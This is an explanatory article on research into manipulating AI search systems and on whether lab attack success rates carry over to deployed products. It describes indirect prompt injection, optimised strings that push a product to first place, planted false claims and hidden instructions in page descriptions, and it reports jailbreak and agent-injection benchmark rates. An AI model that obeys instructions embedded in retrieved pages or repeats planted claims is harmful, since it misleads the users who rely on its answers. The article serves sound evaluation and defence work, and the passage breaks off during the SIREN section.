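# From controlled manipulation experiments to deployed AI search: what the results show about real products

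## AI search systems and the experiments that try to manipulate them

An AI search system retrieves web pages or documents and has a language model (a program trained to produce text) write an answer from them, usually with citations. Examples include ChatGPT's search function, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. While a conventional search engine returns a list of links for the user to compare, an AI search system shows the user a finished answer before any of the pages it draws on.

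This gives people who publish on the web a reason to write for the model. A shop may want its product at the top of a recommendation, and a propagandist may want a claim repeated as fact. Since 2023, researchers have been testing manipulated pages, which are written or altered to change an AI search system's rankings, citations or answers. In many of these tests, the manipulation works. But researchers ran a large share of them on systems they had built themselves, or on models they gave the page to directly. The companies behind the popular products disclose little about their retrieval, ranking and safeguards, so a high success rate in the laboratory may or may not hold for Perplexity or ChatGPT. Knowing how these products get from a query to an answer helps in judging whether it does.

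### From query to answer

In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) surveyed ten AI search systems, five commercial and five open-source, and summarised how they work as one common sequence of steps.

An AI search system may answer without searching. According to developer documentation from OpenAI and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the model determines whether to run a search or answer from what it learned in training. ChatGPT ran no search for about three quarters of the queries that Chen and colleagues sent it, though these were unusual queries taken from search spam, and they often contained illegal terms.

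If the system does search, it usually rewrites the query first. "Affordable coffee machine" might become "best budget coffee maker 2026", or several queries at once. Eight of the ten systems clearly indicate that they rewrite queries. So a page stuffed with the user's exact words may be matching words the system never searches for.

The retriever then finds candidate pages, either through an outside search engine such as Google or in the company's own index. In the AWS tool, each result consists of a title, an address and a snippet of content, so a manipulation elsewhere on the page may never reach the model through that search. A reranker then reorders the candidates and shortens the list. The retriever narrows the collection first because rerankers typically take more computation to run. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process formally. The retriever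 scores all *N* documents in a collection and passes on the top *n*, the reranker passes on the top *k* of those, and the generator, the model that writes the answer, recommends *m* of them, with *m* ≤ *k* ≤ *n* ≤ *N*. In the paper's own pipeline, *n* was 10, *k* was 5 and *m* was 3.

The remaining search material goes into the context, the text the generator reads, which also contains the user's question and the company's instructions. Exposure means that the manipulated page enters the context. Space there is limited. OpenAI lets developers choose how much search material the model receives, and it caps the total.

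The generator then writes the answer and attaches citations. A page can influence the wording without being cited, or be cited for a sentence that draws little from it. OpenAI notes that its model often consults more URLs than it cites. The model may also read the first results, rewrite the query and search again, which brings in pages that match a query no human wrote.

### What outsiders can see

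An outsider who tests a commercial product can see the first and last steps of this sequence but only parts of the middle. Testers can see the most through the interfaces that companies sell to developers. OpenAI's developer interface returns a record of each search call, usually with the queries, and shows when a reasoning model opened a page or searched within one. On request, it also returns every address consulted, so a tester can check whether a manipulated page was among them. But these records don't include the ranking scores or the pages that the search engine found and dropped, and the list of addresses doesn't show which passages the model read. The developer interface may also differ from the public website in its instructions and settings, so a result from one is only indirect evidence about the other.

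Chen and colleagues ran into this limit. They installed the open-source systems on their own machines and read the server logs, but for the closed products they had documentation, some interface data and the visible output. Their results give no separate retrieval figure for ChatGPT or Gemini. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied ten consumer products in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They also observed the pipeline "from the outside", and they complain that the platforms reveal little about how they select citations.

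### Kinds of manipulation

The word "manipulation" covers quite different effects. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five, and the coffee query can illustrate them all.

In ranking manipulation, the attacker's content leaves the facts unchanged but moves a product, source or citation up or down the ranking, contrary to the user's stated criteria. For example, a $199 machine might top a list of affordable ones. This can happen in the retriever, the reranker or the generator.

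An attacker can plant false evidence by publishing a page with a false claim, such as that a rival's heating element fails within a year, which the AI search system then repeats in its answer. The page contains no instructions to the model and only has to pass for a source. Corrupting data fields is a similar attack, in which the system treats a value the attacker controls, such as an author name or product identifier, as trusted data. The two attacks can differ little when the system only writes an answer, but they differ more when software acts on the value, for instance by placing an order.

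Embedded instructions are text addressed to the model, such as a line telling it to recommend one brand. Qian and colleagues say this label should apply only if the attacker's goal comes about more often with the page than with a neutral twin, a copy that has the same facts and format but no instruction. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the instruction or the surrounding facts changed the answer.

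Attacks on the fetching step don't depend on a language model, because they do their harm before any text reaches the generator. A page might redirect the system's fetcher to an address it should not contact, or make the fetcher use excessive resources to load it.

The categories can overlap in one trial, and a simple count can fail to separate them. Qian and colleagues ran a small experiment with llms.txt, a file in which a site owner can describe a website to AI systems. They gave GPT-4.1 mini correct evidence for 24 factual questions along with a manipulated version of the file, and the model gave the false answer the attacker wanted to at least 21 of them. Half of the files contained an instruction and half only stated a falsehood, so the count combines two kinds of manipulation.

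Research on these effects has two main starting points. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will later retrieve, without needing access to the user's conversation. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative engine optimisation, in which a page is rewritten so that AI answers give it more prominence, and presented it as a way to help site owners.

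Vendors now sell generative engine optimisation (GEO) as a service, and Google (2026) has published guidance for site owners that includes a section on misconceptions about it. It is hard to say where GEO becomes manipulation. One of the original techniques is to add statistics to a page. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this technique to 80 invented products, using a prompt that permitted hypothetical data. An automated checker flagged all 80 descriptions for numbers that conflicted with the product specifications or had no support in them. By the definitions above, this looks more like planted evidence than better writing.

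### A controlled experiment, choice by choice

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, asked whether a seller could push a product to the top of an AI recommendation by adding a string of text to its page. The experiment is small, which makes it easy to count how much the researchers settled in advance:

- The model was Llama-2, whose weights are public. The method depends on this, because the algorithm that builds the string picks a fragment at random and uses the model's internal gradients to choose what to replace it with.
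- The prompt combined a general instruction to return a ranked, numbered list, the product data, and a single request for an affordable coffee machine.
- The competitors were invented too. The whole catalogue held ten coffee machines, each a line of structured data with a name, description, price, rating and the like. There were no independent reviews and no rival shops.
- The manipulated page was one entry in that catalogue. Kumar and Lakkaraju tried two: a $199 machine that the model almost never recommended, and an $89 machine that usually came second.
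- Retrieval did not take place. They assumed that the system had already found the target and passed it to the model.
- Success meant a better rank, above all first place, with products ranked by the order in which the answer first mentioned them. The algorithm optimised the string for exactly this, an answer that opens with the target as number one.

The $199 machine went from absent to first place within 100 rounds of optimisation. The finished string greatly increased its chances of coming first, based on a comparison of 200 runs with the string and 200 without it.

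The order of the products in the prompt also mattered a good deal. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list, the string improved the expensive machine's rank in only about 40% of runs and made no difference in about 60%. For the cheaper machine, gains and losses in rank roughly cancelled out. Building the string on shuffled lists restored much of the lost effect, which suggests that the first version was partly fitted to one product order.

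This is good evidence that some string can have this effect on Llama-2 with this catalogue and this request. The 200 runs all repeat that one situation, so they show how reliable the effect is there, but not how often it would occur with other queries or models. Kumar and Lakkaraju cite earlier work in which strings from the same algorithm also worked on GPT-4, but they used only open models in their own experiment.

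### Four test designs

Other researchers have given up some of these controls in order to get closer to real products. Their tests fall into four designs.

| Design | What the researcher fixes | What stays free | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-context test | The pages in the model's input, their text, the prompt | What the model writes | Kumar and Lakkaraju |
| End-to-end test on a research pipeline | The document collection, the queries, the retriever, reranker and generator | Whether the page gets through retrieval and reranking, and what the model then writes | Yin and colleagues |
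| Directed product test | The pages, the address or site to read, the request | How the product opens and reads the pages, its hidden instructions and safeguards, the answer | Kong and colleagues |
| Live-web test | The published text, where and when it appears, the questions | Indexing, competing pages, the decision to search, rewriting, ranking, the answer | Liu and colleagues |

Most research on generative engine optimisation uses fixed-context tests, in which the pool of documents stays constant. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes this as the standard protocol for comparing methods. In their main experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues took the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one of them and had GPT-3.5 answer from the five. The best technique, adding quotations, raised a measure of the page's share of the answer from 19.3 to 27.2. Because nothing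 else changed, the rewriting probably caused the increase. However, the test cannot detect whether a rewrite would push the page out of the top five, and Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure effects on search ranking.

In an end-to-end test, an attack can fail before it reaches the generator. Yin and colleagues inserted altered product descriptions into a shopping collection, rebuilt the index and ran the whole pipeline. They also ran the same attacks with the context frozen, and the comparison shows how many attacks fail that early. Researchers can inspect every stage of this pipeline, but it is an experimental one that uses a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as both reranker and generator. A company's pipeline may filter more or less strictly.

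A directed product test uses the hidden parts of a real product, except for open search. Kong and colleagues published their product pages on a public website, then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok either the addresses of six pages or the address of one page that linked to them, and asked them to read and rank the pages. Although the paper's title suggests otherwise, the AI products never had to find these pages among everything else on the web. Restricting a search to the researcher's own site similarly avoids open search, and Chen and colleagues did this with 450 test websites.

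Only a live-web test requires the product to find the planted content itself. Liu and colleagues posted articles on public platforms, then questioned the products over several days. The articles contained invented names, phrases or figures as markers, so an answer that repeated one could be traced to the post. A positive result from such a test is the best evidence about actual use. A negative result is hard to interpret, because the page may not have been indexed, may have been passed over for a competing page, or may have reached the model without affecting the answer.

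Studies of well-known products differ in design, so readers can't infer the design from the product's name. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by placing instructions in a local page that the chatbot read through the sidebar of the Edge browser. They used a local page to avoid putting injections on the public web, and this setup is closest to a directed product test. Aggarwal and colleagues describe their experiment on Perplexity as "in the wild", but it was a fixed-context test on a commercial product. Perplexity did not let users specify web addresses, so the researchers uploaded the source texts as files and had it answer from those files alone. The improvements they report, up to 37% on one measure, apply to text that the researchers had already given the model.

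## What it means for an experimental result to generalise

Aggarwal and colleagues changed Perplexity's answers by rewriting files they had uploaded themselves. An experimental result like this generalises if the cause also has its effect in settings the experimenters did not test. Here, the question is whether the same rewriting would work on pages that Perplexity finds on its own. Social scientists have worked on the problem of generalisation since the 1950s, and most of their vocabulary applies fairly well to AI search.

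### Kinds of validity

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) give a standard version of that vocabulary in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*. Their chapter *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* defines validity as the approximate truth of an inference. Validity is a property of conclusions rather than experiments, so the same data can support one conclusion well and another hardly at all.

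Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the outcome in the experiment itself. If a product cites a manipulated page but would have cited the neutral version just as often, the manipulation did not cause the citation. Fixed-context tests tend to have high internal validity.

Construct validity is how well the general words researchers use, such as "visibility" or "success", correspond to what they actually manipulated or measured (Cook, 2018). Suppose a study reports how often an AI search system "recommends" a brand, but its automated judge counts every mention. An answer that warns against the brand would then count as a recommendation. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the criterion researchers care about from the judge they use to apply it, and note that the judge is often a poor proxy for it.

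External validity concerns whether the causal relationship still holds when the people, settings, treatments or measurements change. (Shadish and colleagues have a fourth kind, statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether treatment and outcome vary together at all, and how strongly.)

Shadish and colleagues treat the distinction between internal and external validity as separate from the distinction between laboratory and field. A live-web test can have poor internal validity, for instance if a news story on the same topic breaks after the researchers publish their page. Testing a real product also doesn't make a result general, since the result may still rest on one product, one week and twenty queries.

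### Queries, pages, success criteria and products

A real effect can disappear in a new setting because most causes work only when other conditions are present. Shadish and colleagues give the example of a match, which starts a forest fire only if there is also oxygen, dry leaves and no rain. Another of their examples is the cancer drug Endostatin, which shrank tumours in one Boston laboratory. Other respected researchers could not reproduce this, even with drugs shipped from that laboratory, until they went there and learned how to store, handle and inject the drug. Similarly, a manipulated page needs a query that retrieves it, a reranker that keeps it and a prompt under which the model acts on it, all of which experimenters often supply.

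Following the psychologist Lee Cronbach, Shadish and colleagues describe every experiment by its units, treatments, outcomes and settings. They sometimes count time separately. For AI search, these become:

| Element | In AI search | How a test might differ from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Queries, and the users who send them | English shopping questions only, when users ask about everything |
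| Treatments | Page designs, including the number of pages | One optimised string, when a marketer might publish fifty ordinary articles |
| Outcomes | Success criteria | A higher rank, when the seller cares about purchases |
| Settings | Products, their versions and the date | An open model with ten supplied documents, when users have ChatGPT as it is this month |

*E-GEO* (2025), a testbed for rewriting product listings, differs from deployed AI search in several ways. Its data are in English and reflect the users of one Reddit forum, r/BuyItForLife. All its products come from Amazon, so it measures each rewrite against a listing already written in Amazon's style. It tests public models instead of the deployed systems and uses rank as a proxy for exposure and revenue. These are sensible choices for a testbed, but a reader who wants to apply the results to a German travel query on Gemini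 has to account for every one of these differences.

Whether manipulation works or barely works on a deployed product can depend entirely on the treatment tested. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) is an audit of deployed commercial systems through their official developer interfaces. Rewriting a page moved it very little in the generated rankings, but the results on brand identity suggest that signing a page with a well-known brand's name does work.

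The date of a result should be stated along with its settings, because companies change their products. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a sound causal result about an AI system does not by itself cover other versions of that system.

*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) attaches a formal assumption to each of the four elements. For units, the assumption is roughly that, after adjusting for measured features, selection into the experiment is unrelated to how strongly a unit responds. Researchers who test only queries on which they expect an attack to work are likely to violate this assumption. Egami and Hartman also insist that researchers state the population and context they want to generalise to, because no experiment is valid for all of them. The claim "AI search is vulnerable" specifies neither, so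 nobody can check whether an experiment supports it.

### Existence, rate and comparative claims

How much the gaps matter depends on what someone wants to claim.

An existence claim is a claim that an effect can occur, such as that some page can make a particular product repeat a false price. One reproducible case proves it for that product on that date. The case needs a control to show that the page caused the answer, and repetition to rule out chance, but it does not need typical queries. In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments on the grounds that they show "what can occur, even if it rarely does".

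Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that tries to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI system changes the odds that the system is capable of it. If the test procedure would report a success by mistake with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies those odds by 1/ε. When ε is 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold. A failed attempt barely changes the odds if the behaviour is rare.

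One example is enough to prove an existence claim, but only for the system tested. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to follow instructions on a web page. Their result remains true of Bing Chat as it was then, and it gives a reason to test later products, but it doesn't prove how those products behave.

A rate claim gives the share of cases in which an effect occurs, so it depends on which cases are counted. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability in some population, much as a survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival for patients outside the trial. To define that probability, a researcher has to state the success criterion, the distribution of attack goals and the conditions of the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues work mainly with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests, so their distribution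 is over harmful requests. For AI search, it would be over queries. Without a stated distribution, the percentage describes only the trials that the researchers ran.

Kaur lists three requirements for inferring behaviour in deployment from test results: there must be enough trials, the test inputs must represent what the deployed system receives, and the result must hold beyond the particular inputs tested. Kaur also stresses that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method as well as the model, so changing any of these gives a different rate even if the model stays the same.

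The cleanest way to get representative inputs is to draw them at random from a defined population. Shadish and colleagues recommend this wherever it is feasible, but concede that it rarely is. The usual substitute is to pick cases deliberately, either for their variety or because they seem typical. This is reasonable, but no statistical theory then justifies a formal inference to the whole population. Outsiders who test AI search mostly have to choose queries this way, because they have no list of the queries people send.

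A comparative claim is that one method works better than another, or that one product resists manipulation better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a new jailbreak that succeeds 65% of the time, against 40% for an older one. These rates indisputably describe the trials, but they show that the new method is superior only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. Survival rates for two drugs, for example, are not comparable if one covers two years and the other three. Comparability fails easily in AI search. One study counts first places in a list of products, another measures a page's share of the answer, and both report "improvement" in per cent.

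### Carrying a rate over to a product

Sometimes a researcher can calculate what a rate would be in a population that nobody experimented on. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, start from an imaginary randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, one can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by New York's age distribution:

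P∗(Y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(Y | do(x), z) × P∗(z)

For AI search, the symbols could stand for the following:

- Y is the outcome, here that the attack succeeds.
- x is the treatment, here a manipulated page. The "do" means that somebody put the page there on purpose. Pages that happen to contain manipulation may differ from other pages in many ways, so merely observing them would not isolate its effect.
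- z is the kind of query, which plays the part of age.
- P stands for probabilities in the experiment, and P∗ for probabilities in the target, such as a commercial product with its real users.

P(Y | do(x), z) is the success rate the experimenters measured on queries of kind z. P∗(z) is the share of the product's queries that are of that kind, and P∗(Y | do(x)) is the success rate to expect in the product.

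In an invented example, an attack succeeds on 60% of queries about novel topics, which few other pages cover, and on 5% of queries about contested topics, on which many pages compete. In a test with equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 32.5%. If 2% of real queries concern novel topics and 98% concern contested ones, the formula gives 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.1%. That is about a fifth of the rate in the test, although the product's defences are the same. If 10% of real queries concerned novel topics, the rate would be 10.5%.

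The mix of queries can also change which of two methods does better. Suppose a rival method, also invented, succeeds on 20% of novel queries and 8% of contested ones. Its success rate is lower on the balanced test (14% against 32.5%) but higher on the real mix (8.2% against 6.1%). If one method were better on both kinds of query, it would do better on any mix of the two, and a researcher could say so without knowing the real mix.

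The formula gives the success rate with the page in place. Subtracting the neutral twin's success rate, calculated the same way, gives the effect of the manipulation.

### Where the formula fails

The most obvious difficulty is that outsiders don't know P∗(z). If they know nothing about the mix of queries, they can only say that the success rate in the invented example is between 5% and 60%. Public collections of queries can narrow this range, but they are themselves skewed. The mix also includes queries that trigger no search, on which any attack that depends on retrieval has a success rate of zero. ChatGPT's behaviour in the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that there could be many such queries.

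Even a known mix doesn't help if z is the wrong variable. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language proficiency, which correlates with age but doesn't change how people respond to the treatment. If the only difference is that New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier, reweighting by proficiency gives the wrong answer, and the Los Angeles result should be used unchanged. "Novel topic" could be a similar stand-in. The attacker may benefit from the lack of competing pages rather than from novelty. Novel topics have few competitors in a small test collection, but on the web a new event can attract hundreds of articles within hours. In that case, the 60% would not hold for novel queries in the product.

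The hidden ranking steps cause a different problem. The formula requires that the treatment does not affect z, but how a page is written partly determines whether it enters the context, so the formula can't handle exposure the way it handles the kind of query. For variables that lie between cause and outcome, Pearl and Bareinboim weight by P∗(z | do(x)), the distribution of z in the target once the treatment is in place. If the attack cannot succeed without exposure, its overall success rate is how often the page gets into the context multiplied by how often the attack succeeds once the page is there. With invented rates of 10% and 60%, the result is 6%.

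Fixed-context tests measure only success after exposure and, as Yin and colleagues point out, implicitly assume that the page reached the model. An end-to-end test on a research pipeline also measures exposure, but not the exposure the page would get in a commercial product. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) includes a retrieval step, but its experiments leave out other mechanisms that act in deployed systems before the model reads the page. Its limitations section lists web crawling, admission to the index, freshness and source authority.

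Lastly, the formula needs a measured success rate for every kind of query or condition in the target. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, meaning that each kind of case in the target population must have had some chance of entering the trial. If the trial's design excluded some kinds altogether, researchers must either add further assumptions or narrow the target, according to *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026). Similarly, *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (2022) explains that researchers cannot use these methods to extend a result about people with a body mass index above 35 to a population merely at risk of obesity, in which nobody has an index that high.

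This is a serious obstacle for AI search, because the untested condition is often the product itself. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) warns against adjusting for a variable that completely separates the study from the target, such as hospital type when all the trial sites were teaching hospitals and the target is community clinics. If every trial used an open pipeline, whether a system runs on a company's own retriever, reranker and filters is such a variable, and reweighting the queries cannot fill the gap. Many studies have this gap. The table of studies in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, includes one experiment that used two open-weight systems with fixed lists of five documents, another that supplied fixed lists of ten products, and a third that tested a stealth attack on open models but not on any commercial system.

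Pearl and Bareinboim propose drawing a diagram of the causal process and marking every mechanism that might differ between study and target. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it is the same in both. If every mechanism is marked, none of the study's results carry over. For a closed product, an outsider would have to mark the retriever, the reranker, the company's instructions, the filters and often the model. Papers seldom include anything like this. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Limitations sections list what might go wrong but rarely what would have to be true for the result to hold elsewhere.

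### The argument from a shared model

One assumption often made in private is that a product with a similar model shares the weakness found in the laboratory. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. In the experiment, the manipulated page made the model give the attacker's answer more often than a neutral twin did.
2. The product's generator is the same model, or one that responds to such a page in the same way.
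3. In the product, the page gets through retrieval and reranking and into the context.
4. Nothing else in the product cancels the effect, whether the company's instructions, the competing pages or a filter on the input or the answer.

If all four hold, the page changes the answers that the product's users receive. A well-controlled experiment on the model establishes only the first.

Researchers need separate evidence that the model in an experiment behaves like the one in a product. Even if a company says which model its product uses, that model can behave differently under other settings. Calling two models "similar" may mean only that they have comparable benchmark scores, so each model's response to manipulated pages needs to be measured.

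Evidence of exposure has to come from the product's ordinary search. The experiments in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) used a mock search interface, and the researchers published no adversarial content on the open web. That was responsible, but it means the results cannot show whether adversarial pages would reach a real product's model.

Checking whether a product lacks countermeasures requires testing the product. A successful directed test shows that the product's model responds to the page and that its safeguards did not stop it, at least on that occasion. A directed test does not show whether the product would encounter the page through open search. If the test fails, an outsider can't easily tell whether the model resisted or a filter removed the text.

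The argument is much stronger with a more modest conclusion. In every AI search system of the usual design, retrieved text enters the same context as the company's instructions, so text from strangers can affect the answer. These products therefore share a mechanism, not just a surface resemblance. Shadish and colleagues count an explanation of how a cause works among the main grounds on which scientists generalise, and call such explanations essential to transferring a causal relationship.

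Egami and Hartman distinguish generalising the direction of an effect from generalising its size, and direction requires weaker assumptions. They recommend deliberately varying the populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts, and they offer a statistical test of how far the direction holds across those variations. If an attack works on eight quite different models, with several prompts and page designs, there are decent grounds to expect some effect on a ninth. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright make a similar distinction in a 2018 passage that Collins quotes in *Validity*. They say external validity may mean only that the causal connection recurs, or also that its size stays the same.

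A shared mechanism can therefore justify expecting an effect in an untested product, which is reason enough to test it. It doesn't justify expecting the percentage measured in the laboratory, because the mechanism is the same whether a page reaches the model on 60% of queries or 0.6%. The direction of the effect is also less certain for the whole product than for the model. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes a 2026 experiment by Kim and colleagues, on a non-commercial pipeline, in which rewrites aimed at the later steps made pages do worse in retrieval and reranking. A page can become more persuasive to the model and still lose influence because it reaches the model less often.

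## What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attacker reaches a stated goal. To apply that rate to a product or compare it with another study's rate, readers need to know what the goal was, which trials the total includes, and how often the same outcome would have happened without the attack.

### One word for several events

Suppose a company falsely claims on its web page that its $199 coffee machine is the country's best seller. A user asks an AI search system for an affordable machine. The system lists a rival first and the $199 machine second, mentions that the company calls it the country's best seller, links to the company's page and advises the user to check the claim. Researchers would record a success if they counted top-three places, citations or repetitions of the claim, but a failure if they counted only first places or endorsements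 of the claim.

Some of these events are nested. Every first place is also a top-three place, so the top-three rate can't be lower than the first-place rate. Citation and repetition, however, don't always occur together. When Qian and colleagues gave a model false llms.txt files alongside correct evidence, eight of the answers that repeated the falsehood cited the accurate page, which contradicted them. Someone checking only the citations could have judged all eight answers sound.

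A model can also repeat a claim without endorsing it. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker to try to get a tour operator ranked first in a recommendation by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The attacker put invented review figures into the link and image descriptions on the operator's page. When the operator came second, the model attributed the figures to the business, with phrases such as "claiming to be". Two rounds later, the operator came first and the model stated the figures as fact. Scoring answers by whether they contain the planted figures would give both the same score.

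The denominators of success rates vary as much as the goals. Qian and colleagues propose a separate one for each kind of manipulation. For embedded instructions, it is the number of trials in which the model was exposed to the page; for planted evidence, the number of times the page entered the context; and for ranking manipulation, the number of paired queries. Some live-web studies count only trials after a product has first cited the page. A page's share of an answer is not a success rate.

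For this reason, Qian and colleagues do not pool the results of the studies they reviewed. Their table includes 31% for GPT-4 following instructions planted in fixed prompts, 58% for attacks on an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), and 94% for how often a planted document appeared among the top five retrieved. The 94% figure measures only retrieval, which happens before the model writes an answer.

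Chouldechova and colleagues require that two rates estimate comparable quantities before anyone ranks them. More data can't fix a mismatch. For example, a million trials that count top-three places still can't be used to estimate how often an attack reaches first place.

### What would have happened anyway

An AI search system may recommend a machine because it is good rather than because an attack worked. Jailbreak research has a similar problem. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests on which models were counted as failing between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, with no jailbreak. One of the requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it doesn't break the companies' rules under any reasonable reading. Any success rate on this set partly reflects the choice of requests.

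For a manipulated page, the effect to report is therefore a difference:

Pr(goal | manipulated page) − Pr(goal | neutral twin)

If the probability is 70% with the manipulation and 55% without it, the manipulation adds 15 percentage points, and most of the 70% would have happened anyway. Researchers need repeated answers to the same input to estimate either probability, because a model's answers can vary.

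A target's starting rank can greatly affect the success rate, as the results of Caville and colleagues show. Their target business was in the top three after the attack in 68.5% of trials. But in one of their eight settings it was already third before the attack, so all 23 trials there counted as successes, including 13 in which its rank didn't improve. Counting only trials in which the business moved into the top three from a lower rank, the figure is 50%.

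Qian and colleagues want the twin to keep the same facts, the same format and, where possible, the same opportunity for retrieval, because a difference in any of these could explain the result. If only the manipulated page mentions a two-year warranty, the warranty may have influenced the model's answer. If only the manipulated page has a question-and-answer section, that format may have been easier for the model to use. If deleting an instruction leaves the twin much shorter or with fewer of the query's words, the retriever may rank it differently. Harmless text of similar length can replace the deleted instruction.

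The original page is a different control. Caville and colleagues replayed their unmodified sources 160 times, and the target business never came first, which is strong evidence that the edits caused its first-place rankings. But the edits also added text about the business, and comparison with the original page can't show whether ordinary advertising copy of the same length would have helped too. That comparison is enough for a seller who only wants to know whether editing the page helps, but a researcher who attributes the effect to a hidden instruction or a false claim needs the twin.

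Facts and instructions are sometimes easy to separate. If a page tells the model to recommend a machine and also mentions a ten-year warranty, researchers can test the page with the instruction, the warranty, both or neither. Separating them is harder when the page orders the model to give the price as $49 and the real price is $199. Deleting the order also removes the false price, and keeping the price without the order leaves a planted claim on the page. Qian and colleagues call such cases "attribution-uncertain". A researcher can still report the effect of the whole edit, but can't attribute it to the instruction.

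For a plain falsehood with no instruction, the natural twin has the same sentence with the true figure in it.

### How many tries the attacker gets

If one try works with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, at least one of *k* tries works with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack with a 5% chance of success per try has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. So success rates of 5% and 64% can both describe the same page and the same model.

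Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this problem. The researchers reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the algorithm behind Kumar and Lakkaraju's coffee-machine string. They had sampled 392 responses to each request for their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but the older method got one response per request. Even if a single response had a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one success 98% of the time.

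Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the unmodified requests from the set of 160, without a jailbreak. They took 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output more random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in a large published comparison scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. In tests of AI search, the neutral twin should therefore get as many tries as the manipulated page. Otherwise the effect of the extra tries would be mistaken for an effect of the manipulation.

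The most relevant success rate depends on what the attacker wants. A shop gains from each user who sees its product first, so it cares about the share of answers that put its product first. An attacker who wants to steal one password may need to succeed only once. The kind of repeated attempt also matters, because asking the same question again only produces another answer, while rewriting the page after each failure lets the attacker learn.

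Some developers now publish rates by number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a document of test results released with the model in September, includes a benchmark of prompt injections against agents. The benchmark has 37 scenarios, in which the attacker tries to cause harm such as stealing private data or destroying files. The rates below are the probability that an attacker finds a working attack within the stated number of attempts:

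| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

These figures are for agents that take actions, so they don't measure the chance of moving a product up a search answer. They do show how much a rate depends on the test. In July, Anthropic reported 2.0% for Opus 5 at 15 attempts, less than half the September figure. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began running it with filters that can pass a request to an older model.

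The ranking of models can change as well. The September card also describes a coding test in which an automated attacker, trained on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Without the additional safeguard that looks for injections, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5, although Fable 5.1 was the more robust of the two on the benchmark. The attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

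The formula for *k* tries usually overstates what repetition achieves, because some cases are much easier to attack than others. In the July version of the coding test, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had that same independent chance, 200 attempts would produce at least one success in about 67% of scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 13 of 40, or 33%. VentureBeat reports figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer's graphical interface. One attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so the formula predicts a rate above 90% within 12 attempts, but the actual rate after 200 was 78.6%. Researchers should therefore measure the rate at each number of attempts instead of calculating it from the first try.

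### SIREN: half of what?

SIREN, the method of Caville and colleagues, makes up to 20 attempts to get a target business ranked first, stopping once it succeeds. In each attempt, one model edits a web page, a second answers the user's question from that page and several others, and a third reads the business's rank from the answer and reports it to the first. The pages are saved copies of real web pages, and SIREN edits only the copies. The answering model always receives the same pages in the same order, so SIREN is a fixed-context test, although its target models are commercial.

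The researchers used four queries, each asking for a shortlist of restaurants, hotels or tours in a named city, and put each one to both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They ran all 23 of their editing techniques on two of the queries, for 92 trials. On the other two, they ran only eight techniques that had done well before, for another 32 trials.

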